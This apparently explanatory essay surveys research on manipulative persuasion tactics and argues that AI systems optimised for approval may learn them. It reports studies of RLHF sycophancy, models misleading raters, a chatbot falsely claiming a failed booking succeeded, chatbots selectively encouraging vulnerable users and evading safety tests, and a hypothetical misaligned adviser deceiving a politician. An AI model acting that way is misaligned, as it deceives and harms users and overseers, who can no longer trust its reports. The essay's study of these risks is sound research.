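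The evidence for the other principles is weaker. A 2022 meta-analysis of 416 effects found that scarcity modestly increased people's intention to buy, but intention doesn't always lead to a purchase. In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, people bought nearly twice as many raffle tickets from a stranger who had given them a Coke, but later experiments by Burger and colleagues found that the effect of a favour had largely faded after a week. Few experiments isolate how liking someone affects compliance with their requests.

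### Fear, guilt, pity and flattery

An emotional appeal becomes non-rational when it produces a feeling that the facts don't justify, or uses a justified feeling to sell something that wouldn't help.

A persuader who uses fear describes a threat vividly and presents the desired action as the way out: "Inflation is eating your deposit while you sleep, so move it tonight." Most later studies have found that fear persuades, although the first well-known experiment suggested otherwise. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people, and found an average effect of d = 0.29. Fear worked better when the message also told people what they could do about the threat. In the early experiment, published in 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave 200 high-school students a mild, moderate or frightening lecture on tooth decay, or a lecture on something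 else. A week later, the mild version had improved the students' reported dental habits most and the frightening one hardly at all. Much of this research concerns health warnings about real dangers, so we can't tell from it how well an invented danger would persuade people.

Guilt appeals remind someone of a duty and suggest that refusing would betray it, as in "Your parents went without holidays to give you this money, and you let it sit there." Daniel O'Keefe reviewed experiments on these appeals in 2000 and found that more explicit ones made people feel guiltier but persuaded them less, probably because people also resented the speaker. The experiments mostly tested messages from strangers, so they don't prove that Mike's guilt trip on his daughter was unusual.

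An appeal to pity leads the listener to weigh one person's suffering instead of the merits of the request. A salesperson who says "If I don't make this sale, I lose my job" may be telling the truth, but that doesn't make the fund they are selling a good investment. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small and colleagues, people gave about twice as much to a charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions. Another team repeated the experiment in 2023 with about a thousand people and found no such difference.

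Flattery gains some goodwill and may also make checking seem unnecessary, as in "Someone with your experience doesn't need me to go through the small print." Randall Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that ingratiation made people like the flatterer more but didn't reliably bring rewards. Flattery tends to backfire when the other person recognises the motive.

### Framing and selection

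The same fact can seem different depending on what the persuader compares it with. A salesman who uses loss framing takes the result he wants as the starting point and describes anything less as a loss. "You're losing £800 a year by staying put" and "You could gain £800 a year by switching" both describe the gap between the fund's average return and the account's interest, and both leave out the fund's risk.

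In a classic 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the cautious programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent of 152 students chose it over a gamble. When they described the same outcome as 400 people dying for certain, only 22 percent of another 155 students chose it. The Many Labs project repeated this in 2014 with more than 6,000 people and found a solid effect of about d = 0.6, roughly half the original size.

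Talking about losses does not always make a message more convincing. O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen pooled 93 studies of messages about preventing disease, with 21,656 participants. The difference between stressing the benefits of following the advice and stressing the harms of ignoring it was only r = .03, and it favoured the benefits. People apparently respond to health advice differently from how they choose between two gambles on a questionnaire.

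Anchoring pulls a person's estimate towards a number they have just considered. When a salesman tells a saver that "Clients like you usually start with £15,000", £8,000 feels cautious. In the best-known experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, participants spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimates were 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65.

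*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, finds a large average effect (g = 0.825), which remains large after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But the effect is smaller, or absent, for random numbers and for numbers that people happen to see. The wheel-of-fortune experiment is therefore a rather misleading example of anchoring. An asking price or a "usual" investment is normally evidence of what something is worth or what sensible people do, but a salesman can make one up. Even so, *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things, finds only a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments reported.

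Omitting context works because listeners judge the evidence they are given without allowing for what may be missing. A salesman might say that a product "has beaten its rivals three years running" and leave out the two years before that. In 1996 Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Tversky gave students the background to a legal dispute, then the arguments for one side or for both. Students who read one side leaned towards it, although they knew they hadn't heard the other, and they were more confident and less accurate than those who read both. If people don't allow for a gap they know about, they are unlikely to allow for one that an apparently neutral adviser conceals.

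### Repetition and volume

People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have come across it before. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino discovered this illusory truth effect in 1977 by asking students to rate plausible trivia, some true and some false, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings of the repeated statements rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but ratings of new ones did not.

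The usual explanation for why repeated claims seem truer is that repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and people who notice the ease but not its cause treat it as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that ease and truth often go together in ordinary life, so the habit is useful. A claim you have met many times has often come from many people, and if it were false, somebody might have corrected it. A salesman who says "property always recovers" at every meeting makes the claim familiar without adding independent sources. He needn't say it often, since Hassan and Barber repeated trivia up to 27 times and found that the second encounter increased belief the most.

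The best estimate of how much repetition increases belief comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a small to medium effect (g = 0.37) after correcting for signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing. Results varied a great deal between studies. Knowing the facts or being paid for accuracy doesn't seem to protect people much. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the result stated in its title. However, repetition doesn't reliably increase belief in extremely implausible claims. Ye and colleagues also report that in earlier work an explicit "false" label eliminated the effect, while a label saying that fact-checkers disputed the claim did little.

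Flooding means making more separate claims than anyone can answer. The opponent deals with a few, and the audience takes the rest as conceded. Debaters call this the Gish gallop, after the creationist Duane Gish. It works because a claim takes less time to make than to refute. In the interview *The Dark Arts*, a successful competitive debater describes arguing that Russian control of the Arctic would expose America to a hypersonic first strike. He made the claim in ten seconds, but his opponents would have needed a whole speech on submarines, bombers and nuclear doctrine to answer it.

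In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments alone can persuade people by giving students three or nine arguments for a university policy. Students whom the policy would not affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when all nine were weak. Among students whom it would affect, adding weak arguments did not increase agreement. This suggests that the saver, who has a house deposit at stake, may also resist additional weak arguments. But the students had at most nine arguments and enough time to read them, so the result may not hold for someone with more arguments to read or less time.

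### Small requests and large ones

The foot-in-the-door technique begins with a request so small that almost nobody refuses. People who agree come to see themselves as someone who does this sort of thing, and find it harder to refuse a larger request later. For example, a persuader might say "Just open an account with £10 and see how it feels" before asking for £10,000.

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put up a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. About 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Each group had only about 25 people. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, nobody has obtained an effect of that size since. Its direct replication found that the technique worked in Ukraine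 but not in Poland in 2003, and worked in neither country ten years later.

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, found that asking for a small favour before a larger one had an average effect of r = .17 even under the best conditions. It also casts doubt on the usual explanation, that agreeing to the first favour changes how people see themselves. If that were right, a more demanding first favour should make the technique work better, and it didn't. A 2024 study did not support a related theory, that people adjust their opinions to match what they have freely chosen to write. Its nearly 4,900 participants, in 39 laboratories, changed their attitudes about as much when the experimenters gave them little choice.

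In the door-in-the-face technique, the persuader asks for something outrageous, accepts the refusal, and then makes a smaller request. The other person feels obliged to make a concession in return. For example, the persuader might ask someone to put in £20,000 and, when they refuse, ask for just £5,000. Real compromise depends on that sense of obligation, but here the persuader never meant the first request seriously.

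In 1975 Cialdini's team asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. In one experiment, with 72 students, a third of those asked directly agreed, compared with 54 percent of those who had first refused to volunteer two hours a week for at least two years. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) reports a replication with 410 people on a Cologne campus, most of them women. It was successful by the standards of social psychology, with 38 percent agreeing when asked directly and 51 percent after refusing the larger request.

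People who agree to a door-in-the-face request don't always do what they agreed to. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found that the technique had a small average effect on whether people said yes (r = .126) and no significant effect on whether they followed through. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), which covers more studies, found statistically significant effects on both saying yes (r = .14) and following through (r = .08). The technique can also backfire. In an experiment described by the Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique*, sellers who noticed it trusted the other party less and demanded more in their next negotiation.

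The low-ball technique gets people to act by securing their agreement to an attractive offer before revealing the catch. For example, a salesperson might mention a 3 percent exit fee on a "no charges" fund only after the saver has filled in the forms. In a 1978 study by Cialdini and colleagues, 24 percent of students agreed to join an experiment and turned up when they were told at the outset that it began at seven in the morning. When the researchers asked for agreement before mentioning the time, 53 percent agreed and turned up. Burger and Caputo (2015) note that not every later study found the effect.

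Most of these experiments involved good causes, and *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* concludes that neither foot-in-the-door nor door-in-the-face works without one. Both techniques are therefore less promising for selling an investment fund than for recruiting blood donors.

### Doubting your own memory

A persuader can also attack the listener's confidence in what they saw or remember. This is usually called gaslighting, after a 1938 play in which a husband makes the lamps flicker and tells his wife that she is imagining it. He denies what happened and says that something is wrong with her. After enough repetition, especially if nobody else is around to confirm her version, she begins to ask him what is real. A persuader might tell the saver, "I never said it was safe. You do get muddled about money."

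A full experiment on gaslighting would be unethical, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of couples, and the findings conflict. A 2024 study in Israel and the United States found that gaslighting predicted depression even after accounting for other abuse by a partner. A 2025 study found that gaslighting did not predict well-being after accounting for emotional abuse. Researchers also disagree on how to define gaslighting.

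Experiments on memory suggest that some people will remember a childhood event that never happened if they are told a relative described it. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of events from their childhoods. Relatives had supplied all but one, an invented story about getting lost in a shopping centre. Six people came to remember it fully or partly. Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 123 people and counted false memories in 35 percent, though critics dispute how many of these were really memories of being lost. Participants had good reason to believe a story they thought came from a relative, because relatives usually know more about a person's early childhood than the person does.

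### Bad arguments that look like good ones

Fallacies resemble the steps of an honest argument. A straw man replaces what the other person said with something easier to attack. For example, a saver says her deposit must be safe, and a salesman answers, "So you think all investment is gambling?" Restating someone's view before replying is good practice, so a straw man can look fair, but it depends on the listener not comparing the restatement with the original. In a 2009 experiment by George Bizer and colleagues, a straw man worked on readers who had little reason to care about the issue but not on those who did.

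A false dilemma presents only some of the available options and then rules out all but one, as in "Either you invest now or you rent for the rest of your life." The reasoning is valid, but the first premise is false because the saver could leave the money in the account. An appeal to irrelevant authority cites someone whose expertise is in another field, as in "A Nobel-winning chemist keeps his savings here." This gives the saver little reason to invest, because expertise in chemistry doesn't show that someone is good at choosing funds.

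Analogies can also persuade without good reasons. The debater in *The Dark Arts* once had to defend cancelling student debt against the objection that subsidies drive up tuition fees. He asked the judge to imagine a supermarket where the government matches every dollar you spend, and then one where it forgives your bill afterwards. The second sounds as though it couldn't affect prices, but shoppers who expected forgiveness would fill their trolleys and drive up prices, which is the objection he had avoided. When he had no time to answer a source, he called its author an internet blogger instead.

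He acknowledges that this fails when someone can check a prediction, when the judge knows which experts to trust, or when listeners already hold strong opinions on something they care about. These conditions are absent from school debates but common elsewhere.

### How gullible people are

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than this catalogue suggests. He reasons that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If our ancestors had lost more by listening than they gained, natural selection would have favoured those who ignored what others told them, and there would soon have been no point in talking. He concludes that people must have inherited ways of sorting good information from bad, which Dan Sperber, Mercier and colleagues called "epistemic vigilance" in 2010.

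Mercier now prefers "open vigilance", because the same abilities also let us accept things we would otherwise reject. He points out that an omnivore must be both more open to new foods than a koala and more careful about poison. We check whether a claim fits what we already believe, whether its source is competent and has a motive to mislead us, and whether the arguments are good. Mercier predicts that people who are too tired or distracted to use the more sophisticated checks should become more stubborn rather than more gullible. One of Petty's 1976 experiments counts against this, because distraction made students agree more with weak arguments, though it also made them agree less with strong ones.

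The evidence on mass persuasion supports Mercier better. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that advertising and canvassing had zero average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church, which newspapers were accusing of brainwashing, and found that about nine in ten did not join. Mercier also argues that many of people's false beliefs do not affect what they do. For example, of the people who said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, one went there with a rifle, while others left bad reviews.

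The laboratory effects fit this picture better than they first seem to. Asch's participants gave the right answer about two thirds of the time, even when everyone else in the group gave the same wrong one. Studies of illusory truth, the tendency to believe repeated statements, mostly use statements that people have no means of judging and no reason to care about, so familiarity is a better guide than nothing.

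But the evolutionary argument shows only that listening to others benefits people on average. A minority of liars can still prosper among honest speakers, much as counterfeiters depend on most banknotes being real. People are also poor at spotting plain lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled judgements by more than 24,000 people and found that these people told lies from truths 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. Mercier can reply that in ordinary life we judge speakers more by their track record and motives than by their faces. He is probably right, but vigilance then depends heavily on a track record that a patient deceiver can build.

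His evidence is weakest here. A campaign advertisement comes from a stranger with an obvious motive, and voters hear from the other side too. Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in some primaries and ballot measures, though, where voters couldn't simply vote by party. Nearly all the experiments in this section lasted minutes or days. Research on long, trusting relationships that went wrong is mostly interviews and surveys, which can't show how often trust misleads people or what would have happened without it.

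People check claims less when the source has been right before, and they have to, because there is little point in relying on a doctor or a spouse if you check everything they say. Someone who has given accurate advice a hundred times has earned some trust the next time, whatever their motives were. Many of Bernard Madoff's investors came to him through friends who had invested for years, received statements showing steady returns and got their money promptly whenever they asked for it. An honest fund would have given them the same evidence, so not all of them were careless.

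## The argument that an AI would use whatever persuades best

Bernard Madoff set out to deceive his investors. An AI system might come to use similar methods without its developer or anyone else deciding that it should. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A developer trains the system, or its owner instructs it, to produce a belief, an approval or a choice in the people it talks to.
2. The most effective message is not always the best-reasoned one.
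3. Optimisation finds the effective message.
4. Nothing else in training penalises the difference enough.

Optimisation here means any process that tries many possibilities and keeps what scores best, such as training a neural network, or testing a thousand sales messages and keeping the one that sells most. If the premises are true, the system will use either good reasons or non-rational persuasion, depending on which works better in each case. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious.

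### Asking is cheaper than checking

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, set out much of this argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an online essay that draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. Her main point is that it is cheaper to test whether a system persuades people than whether it explains things correctly. A developer can pay people to talk to a system and then ask whether it persuaded them, but has to find experts to check its explanations. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. The same money would buy 500,000 expert checks if each took an hour and cost $200, a plausible but invented figure.

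A developer may train a persuasive system without meaning to. Barnes warned that training on naive customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. She also guessed that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, such as rhetorical flourish and a show of empathy or group loyalty, rather than on long and careful argument. Machine learning is good at imitating such tactics.

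She was not confident that any of this would happen soon. One of her scenarios involved an assistant so reliable in daily life that about half its users would trust it over their friends on questions they couldn't answer themselves. She gave a 30 percent chance that developers could build one at least a year before AI systems were capable of long-term strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up".

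Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI, replied that philosophy has the widest gap between asking people whether an argument persuaded them and checking whether it is correct. Asking is as easy as in any other field, but we have little idea what makes a philosophical explanation correct. An engineer can test a bridge, and a saver can wait three years and see how the fund performed. But if a chatbot argued that we owe nothing to people who will live a thousand years from now, a developer could hire a panel of philosophers to check the argument, and they would disagree. Their verdicts would also partly reflect which of them the argument had persuaded.

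One possible remedy is to have a second AI system present the best counterarguments. This works if people can tell good counterarguments from bad ones. If they can't, the developer has two persuasive systems to worry about, and the user may believe whichever one they heard from last.

### Picking the best of a hundred messages

A simple model can illustrate how selecting for persuasiveness affects the quality of a message's reasons. Its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose that a message's effect on a reader is S + N, where S is the part due to sound reasons and N is the part due to non-rational influence. S and N vary independently from message to message, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). A chatbot writes 100 messages, and the company sends the one with the largest total effect.

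The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. S and N share this gain in proportion to their variances, the squares of their standard deviations. On average, S therefore rises by 2.51 × (variance of S) ÷ √(variance of S + variance of N), and N rises by 2.51 × (variance of N) ÷ the same square root.

| Company selects for | Standard deviation of S | Standard deviation of N | Rise in S | Rise in N |
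|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Total effect | 1 | 2 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| Soundness alone | 1 | 2 | 2.51 | 0 |

When S and N vary equally, the winning message has 1.77 more of each than the average message. When push varies twice as much as soundness, the winner gains four times as much push as soundness, because the variance is four times as large. The message the company sends is then both better argued and pushier than its average message, so a saver who finds good reasons in it can't conclude that they account for most of its persuasiveness. But the saver gets less than half the improvement in reasoning that the company could have achieved by selecting for soundness. If the company picks the best of 10,000 messages instead, both gains grow by about half, and the ratio stays at four to one.

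The assumption that S and N are independent is probably too optimistic. Mentioning the fund's worst year, for example, makes a message sounder but less exciting. If push has twice the standard deviation of soundness and the correlation between them is −0.5, selecting for total effect leaves soundness at the average. With a stronger negative correlation, selection does remove reasons, because the winning message is less sound than the average one.

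Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a similar result for two methods that developers use. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's ratings. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores the model's answers. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, where r is the answer's score, or reward, and β measures how hard the developer optimises.

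Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, the reward model gives 1 to agreement and 0 to correction, and β is 2. After training, the model agrees 76 percent of the time. If it had originally agreed only 0.1 percent of the time, it would now agree 0.7 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues showed in general that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates with a larger multiplier among the original model's answers. They proved a matching theorem for "best-of-N", in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, as in the example of the 100 messages. A model that never flatters anyone would not learn flattery this way, because optimisation can only favour some of the answers a model already gives over others.

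Reward models seem to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues found that higher rewards for agreement were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. This preference probably comes from the people who rate the answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons Anthropic had collected for training and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs.

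### Models that learned to convince their raters

The best-known experiment on misleading raters is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained two small language models. One did a reading task, in which it was given a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other did a programming task, in which it wrote a program to solve a problem.

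The researchers tried three sources of reward. One was a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two chatbots. Another imitated people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of story. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

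Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and ten students who knew the programming language, to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, which was about 5,000 words and word fragments long. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

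| Source of reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were correct about as often after training as before. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on public comparisons.

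The saver's chatbot could have used the trained models' methods. One model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the rater gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The model had also invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it also contradicted itself less and made subtler errors about cause and effect. Training also made the models' programs harder to read, and some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote. The programmers who rated them spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the missed errors.

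Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. They found that the training software had cut the stories off after about 480 words and word fragments. They estimated, using another language model's judgement, that this made 86 to 88 percent of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all. When they repeated the training, the model learned to choose "A" almost every time or "B" almost every time, and to argue for its choice.

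They then switched to a newer model, let it reason step by step, and gave the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, the opposite of the original result. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the study with human raters. Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic, arguing that people in a hurry can't check a long document either.

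The critique is convincing about ordinary training, and the percentages in the table are probably inflated. But the experiment still shows what can happen in the narrower case where the reward model can't identify correct answers and so can't reward them. Training could only make the arguments sound better, and people who could read the whole story were then persuaded of wrong answers more often. This is an extreme case of the developer Barnes described, who asks without checking.

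### Models that learned which users to manipulate

Companies can also train chatbots on ratings from users, which are free. Unlike with paid raters, a chatbot can learn something about a user before the user rates it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Meta model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models.

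In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In other scenarios, it learned to agree with political opinions however extreme, and to leave out the dangers when a user was considering something harmful, such as taking up smoking. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in larger models from Google, though these were still small compared with commercial chatbots.

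The most striking result came from conversations that resembled therapy. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it. When only 2 percent of users were like this, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give everyone else sensible advice. It identified them from the background description it received for each user. The descriptions of vulnerable users usually suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

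Standard tests missed much of this. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users was indistinguishable from it. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

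Williams and colleagues tested simulated users and wrote the vulnerability into the simulation themselves. They concede that one of their scenarios, in which users enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The study therefore doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for bad advice. It does show that a developer can't rely on most users being sensible, because a chatbot can learn during training to identify the exceptions and treat them differently.

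Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined a case closer to the saver's, in which a shopping assistant has more information about the products than the customer does. They compared small models before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction. When one model had information that the cheapest product lacked a feature the customer wanted, it still claimed the feature was there 11.8 percent of the time before training and 67.9 percent afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, its rate of false assurances rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

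Liang and colleagues also estimated what the models "believed" about each product from the probabilities they gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. These estimates changed much less than the models' claims did. The researchers describe the model as having become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. The timing of the reward probably matters a lot here, because a customer who hears that a cheap phone has everything they want is satisfied at once, but might give a very different rating after unpacking it.

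In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its main chatbot models, because the model had become excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts that attributed the flattery to training that gave too much weight to short-term preferences. This case involved real users, though it was a single product failure and not a controlled experiment. Chandna and colleagues also accept that user feedback has caused such problems in practice. Their doubts concern training on the judgements of paid raters, where the developer has more control over what the raters can see.

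### Systems that are not trying to persuade anyone

The argument applies to any AI rewarded for people's approval, even one with no goal of persuading them, because people who approve of an answer have usually come to believe it. Most people who use a chatbot want something like a recipe or a working spreadsheet, and nobody has instructed the chatbot to change their minds, which is a good reason not to assume that every chatbot is trying to persuade its users. But nobody instructed the models in the reading experiment to mislead anyone either.

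The objection is much stronger when the reward doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers fooled raters far less often. But a developer can't do this for advice about buying a fund, because no computer can verify that advice.

A hidden incentive can lead a chatbot to persuade people even if it was never trained to do so. For example, a company might instruct a chatbot to get savers to move into its fund, and the model could draw on the many examples of sales talk it has learned from. Optimisation for persuasion is weaker in this case, because nobody has scored the model on how well it sells the fund. It becomes stronger if the company tests several versions of the instructions and keeps the most profitable one.

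### Training for honesty

Developers optimise for more than approval. Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules against manipulation, and they train their models to follow such rules. If that training penalised non-rational persuasion heavily enough, the argument's last premise would be false, however well such persuasion worked on people.

The best evidence for this optimistic view is the corrected version of the reading experiment. Chandna and colleagues added no special penalty for misleading arguments, but once the model could find the right answer and the reward model had access to the story, telling the truth became an effective way to earn the reward. Developers may therefore be able to prevent much misleading behaviour just by giving raters what they need to check an answer.

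The results from simulated users are less encouraging. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also used a judge model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. But in the booking scenario, the chatbot trained with this filtering stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the judge model to recognise.

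The model of 100 messages can show why a penalty might have this effect. Suppose push varies twice as much as soundness, and half the variance in push comes from things a rater can see, such as a false deadline, and half from things a rater can't see, such as a missing fact. With no penalty, selection raises soundness by 1.12 and total push by 4.49, of which 2.24 is hidden. If raters cancel out all the visible push, soundness rises by 1.45 and total push by 2.90. Both are improvements, but all the remaining push is hidden, so hidden push rises by 2.90 instead of 2.24.

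Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact remedy. They lower the reward for agreeing with the user just enough to stop sycophancy rising above its level in the original model, and prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible. But lowering the reward for all agreement would also discourage a chatbot from agreeing with users who are right, so someone has to check which users are wrong, and that takes a lot of work.

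Outsiders can't easily tell whether honesty training is strong enough in any particular product. Developers may do much better than these experiments, which used small models and fairly simple safeguards. The GPT-4o update shows that at least one large developer released a model with too weak a penalty on flattery, though it was able to reverse the mistake. However, a fact that a model consistently leaves out is harder for users to notice than excessive flattery.

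### Advisers who need no tricks

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from 2026, argues that the salesman is the wrong comparison. It imagines a busy politician whose AI adviser has nearly always been right. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely tells the politician that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. It doesn't flatter or rush the politician, but presents some supporting evidence. When the politician asks for the other side, it gives the weakest counterarguments available.

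If people already believe almost everything a system tells them, a calm and plausible statement may be the most effective message, in which case optimisation wouldn't produce anything more dramatic. This is a serious objection to the idea that a persuasive AI would sound like a pushy salesman, but not to the idea that it would use non-rational persuasion. The politician would believe the adviser just as readily if the adviser's reasons were bad. This doesn't make the politician foolish, just as many of Madoff's investors weren't foolish.

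Barnes's imagined assistant would gain its influence in the same way. She added that a system only has to become the source someone trusts most and keep them coming back before the effect of each conversation wears off, so no single conversation needs to change their mind permanently.

The politician's story depends on the large assumption that the AI is trying hard to convince people of particular falsehoods. The essay suggests this could happen if a foreign government had tampered with the AI's training, or if the AI was seeking power for itself. Current training methods are poorly suited to teaching a model to build trust over months and exploit it later. Barnes pointed out that what people say they believe right after a conversation is a short-term signal that may not match what they really believe or do. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but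 this was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps did.

But an assistant can earn trust just by being useful, without any such plan. Its owner could then add a hidden incentive, and the assistant would already have a record of honest advice that no salesman could match. A rival AI system might point out the evidence the assistant left out, if the user consulted one and knew which to believe.

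### When the best argument wins

Perhaps sound arguments persuade best. People are less gullible than the literature on sales techniques suggests, and Aristotle thought that true things were generally easier to prove. Suppose that, in the model of 100 messages, push varies only a quarter as much as soundness. Selecting for effect then raises soundness by 2.43, almost as much as selecting for soundness alone, and raises push by only 0.15. In that case, however hard a company optimised its chatbot for sales, the chatbot would end up reasoning well.

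One reply is that the premise is only that the most effective message is *not always* the best-reasoned one. Sound argument could persuade best for most people and most subjects and still work less well than manipulation on the 2 percent whom a chatbot has learned to recognise. A stronger reply is that the owner usually chooses the conclusion before the chatbot writes anything. If the fund is wrong for this saver, no sound argument shows that they should buy it, so a chatbot instructed to sell it can't rely on good reasoning, even if good reasoning would persuade better than manipulation when both were available.

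This premise is the plainly empirical one, because it is about how people respond to messages. To find out how much non-rational persuasion adds, and for whom, researchers have to show people messages and measure how far they change their minds. They can't work it out from how developers train models. By contrast, whether a system is rewarded for approval or instructed to sell is usually clear to whoever built it. The claim that selection finds effective messages is close to a mathematical result, provided that the messages vary and the feedback measures their effect. The strength of honesty training is also a matter of fact, but it differs from one developer to the next.

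## How the persuasive power of language models is measured

Researchers measure how well a chatbot persuades in much the same way as doctors measure the effect of a drug. They give some people the persuasive conversation and others something harmless, then compare the two groups. The usual experiment has five steps:

1. Everyone rates how much they agree with a statement, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).
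2. A computer assigns each person at random to the persuasive conversation or to a control, such as a chat about gardening.
3. Everyone has their conversation.
4. Everyone rates the same statement again.
5. The researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, allowing for where each group started.

The persuasive effect is the change in people's ratings that the conversation caused. Measuring it requires a control group because ratings can change without any persuasion. Someone can answer 30 and then, fifteen minutes later, 36 without having heard an argument. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss their savings with a chatbot may already be tempted to move the money.

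### From four averages to one effect

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 savers rate the statement "I should move my deposit into the fund". Half then talk to the company's sales chatbot, and the other half chat about gardening.

| Group | Average starting rating | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sales chatbot (100 savers) | 34 | 48 |
| Gardening chat (100 savers) | 30 | 32 |

The final ratings differ by 16 points, but the chatbot's group happened to start 4 points higher. Researchers correct for this with a formula:

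effect = (difference in final ratings) − b × (difference in starting ratings)

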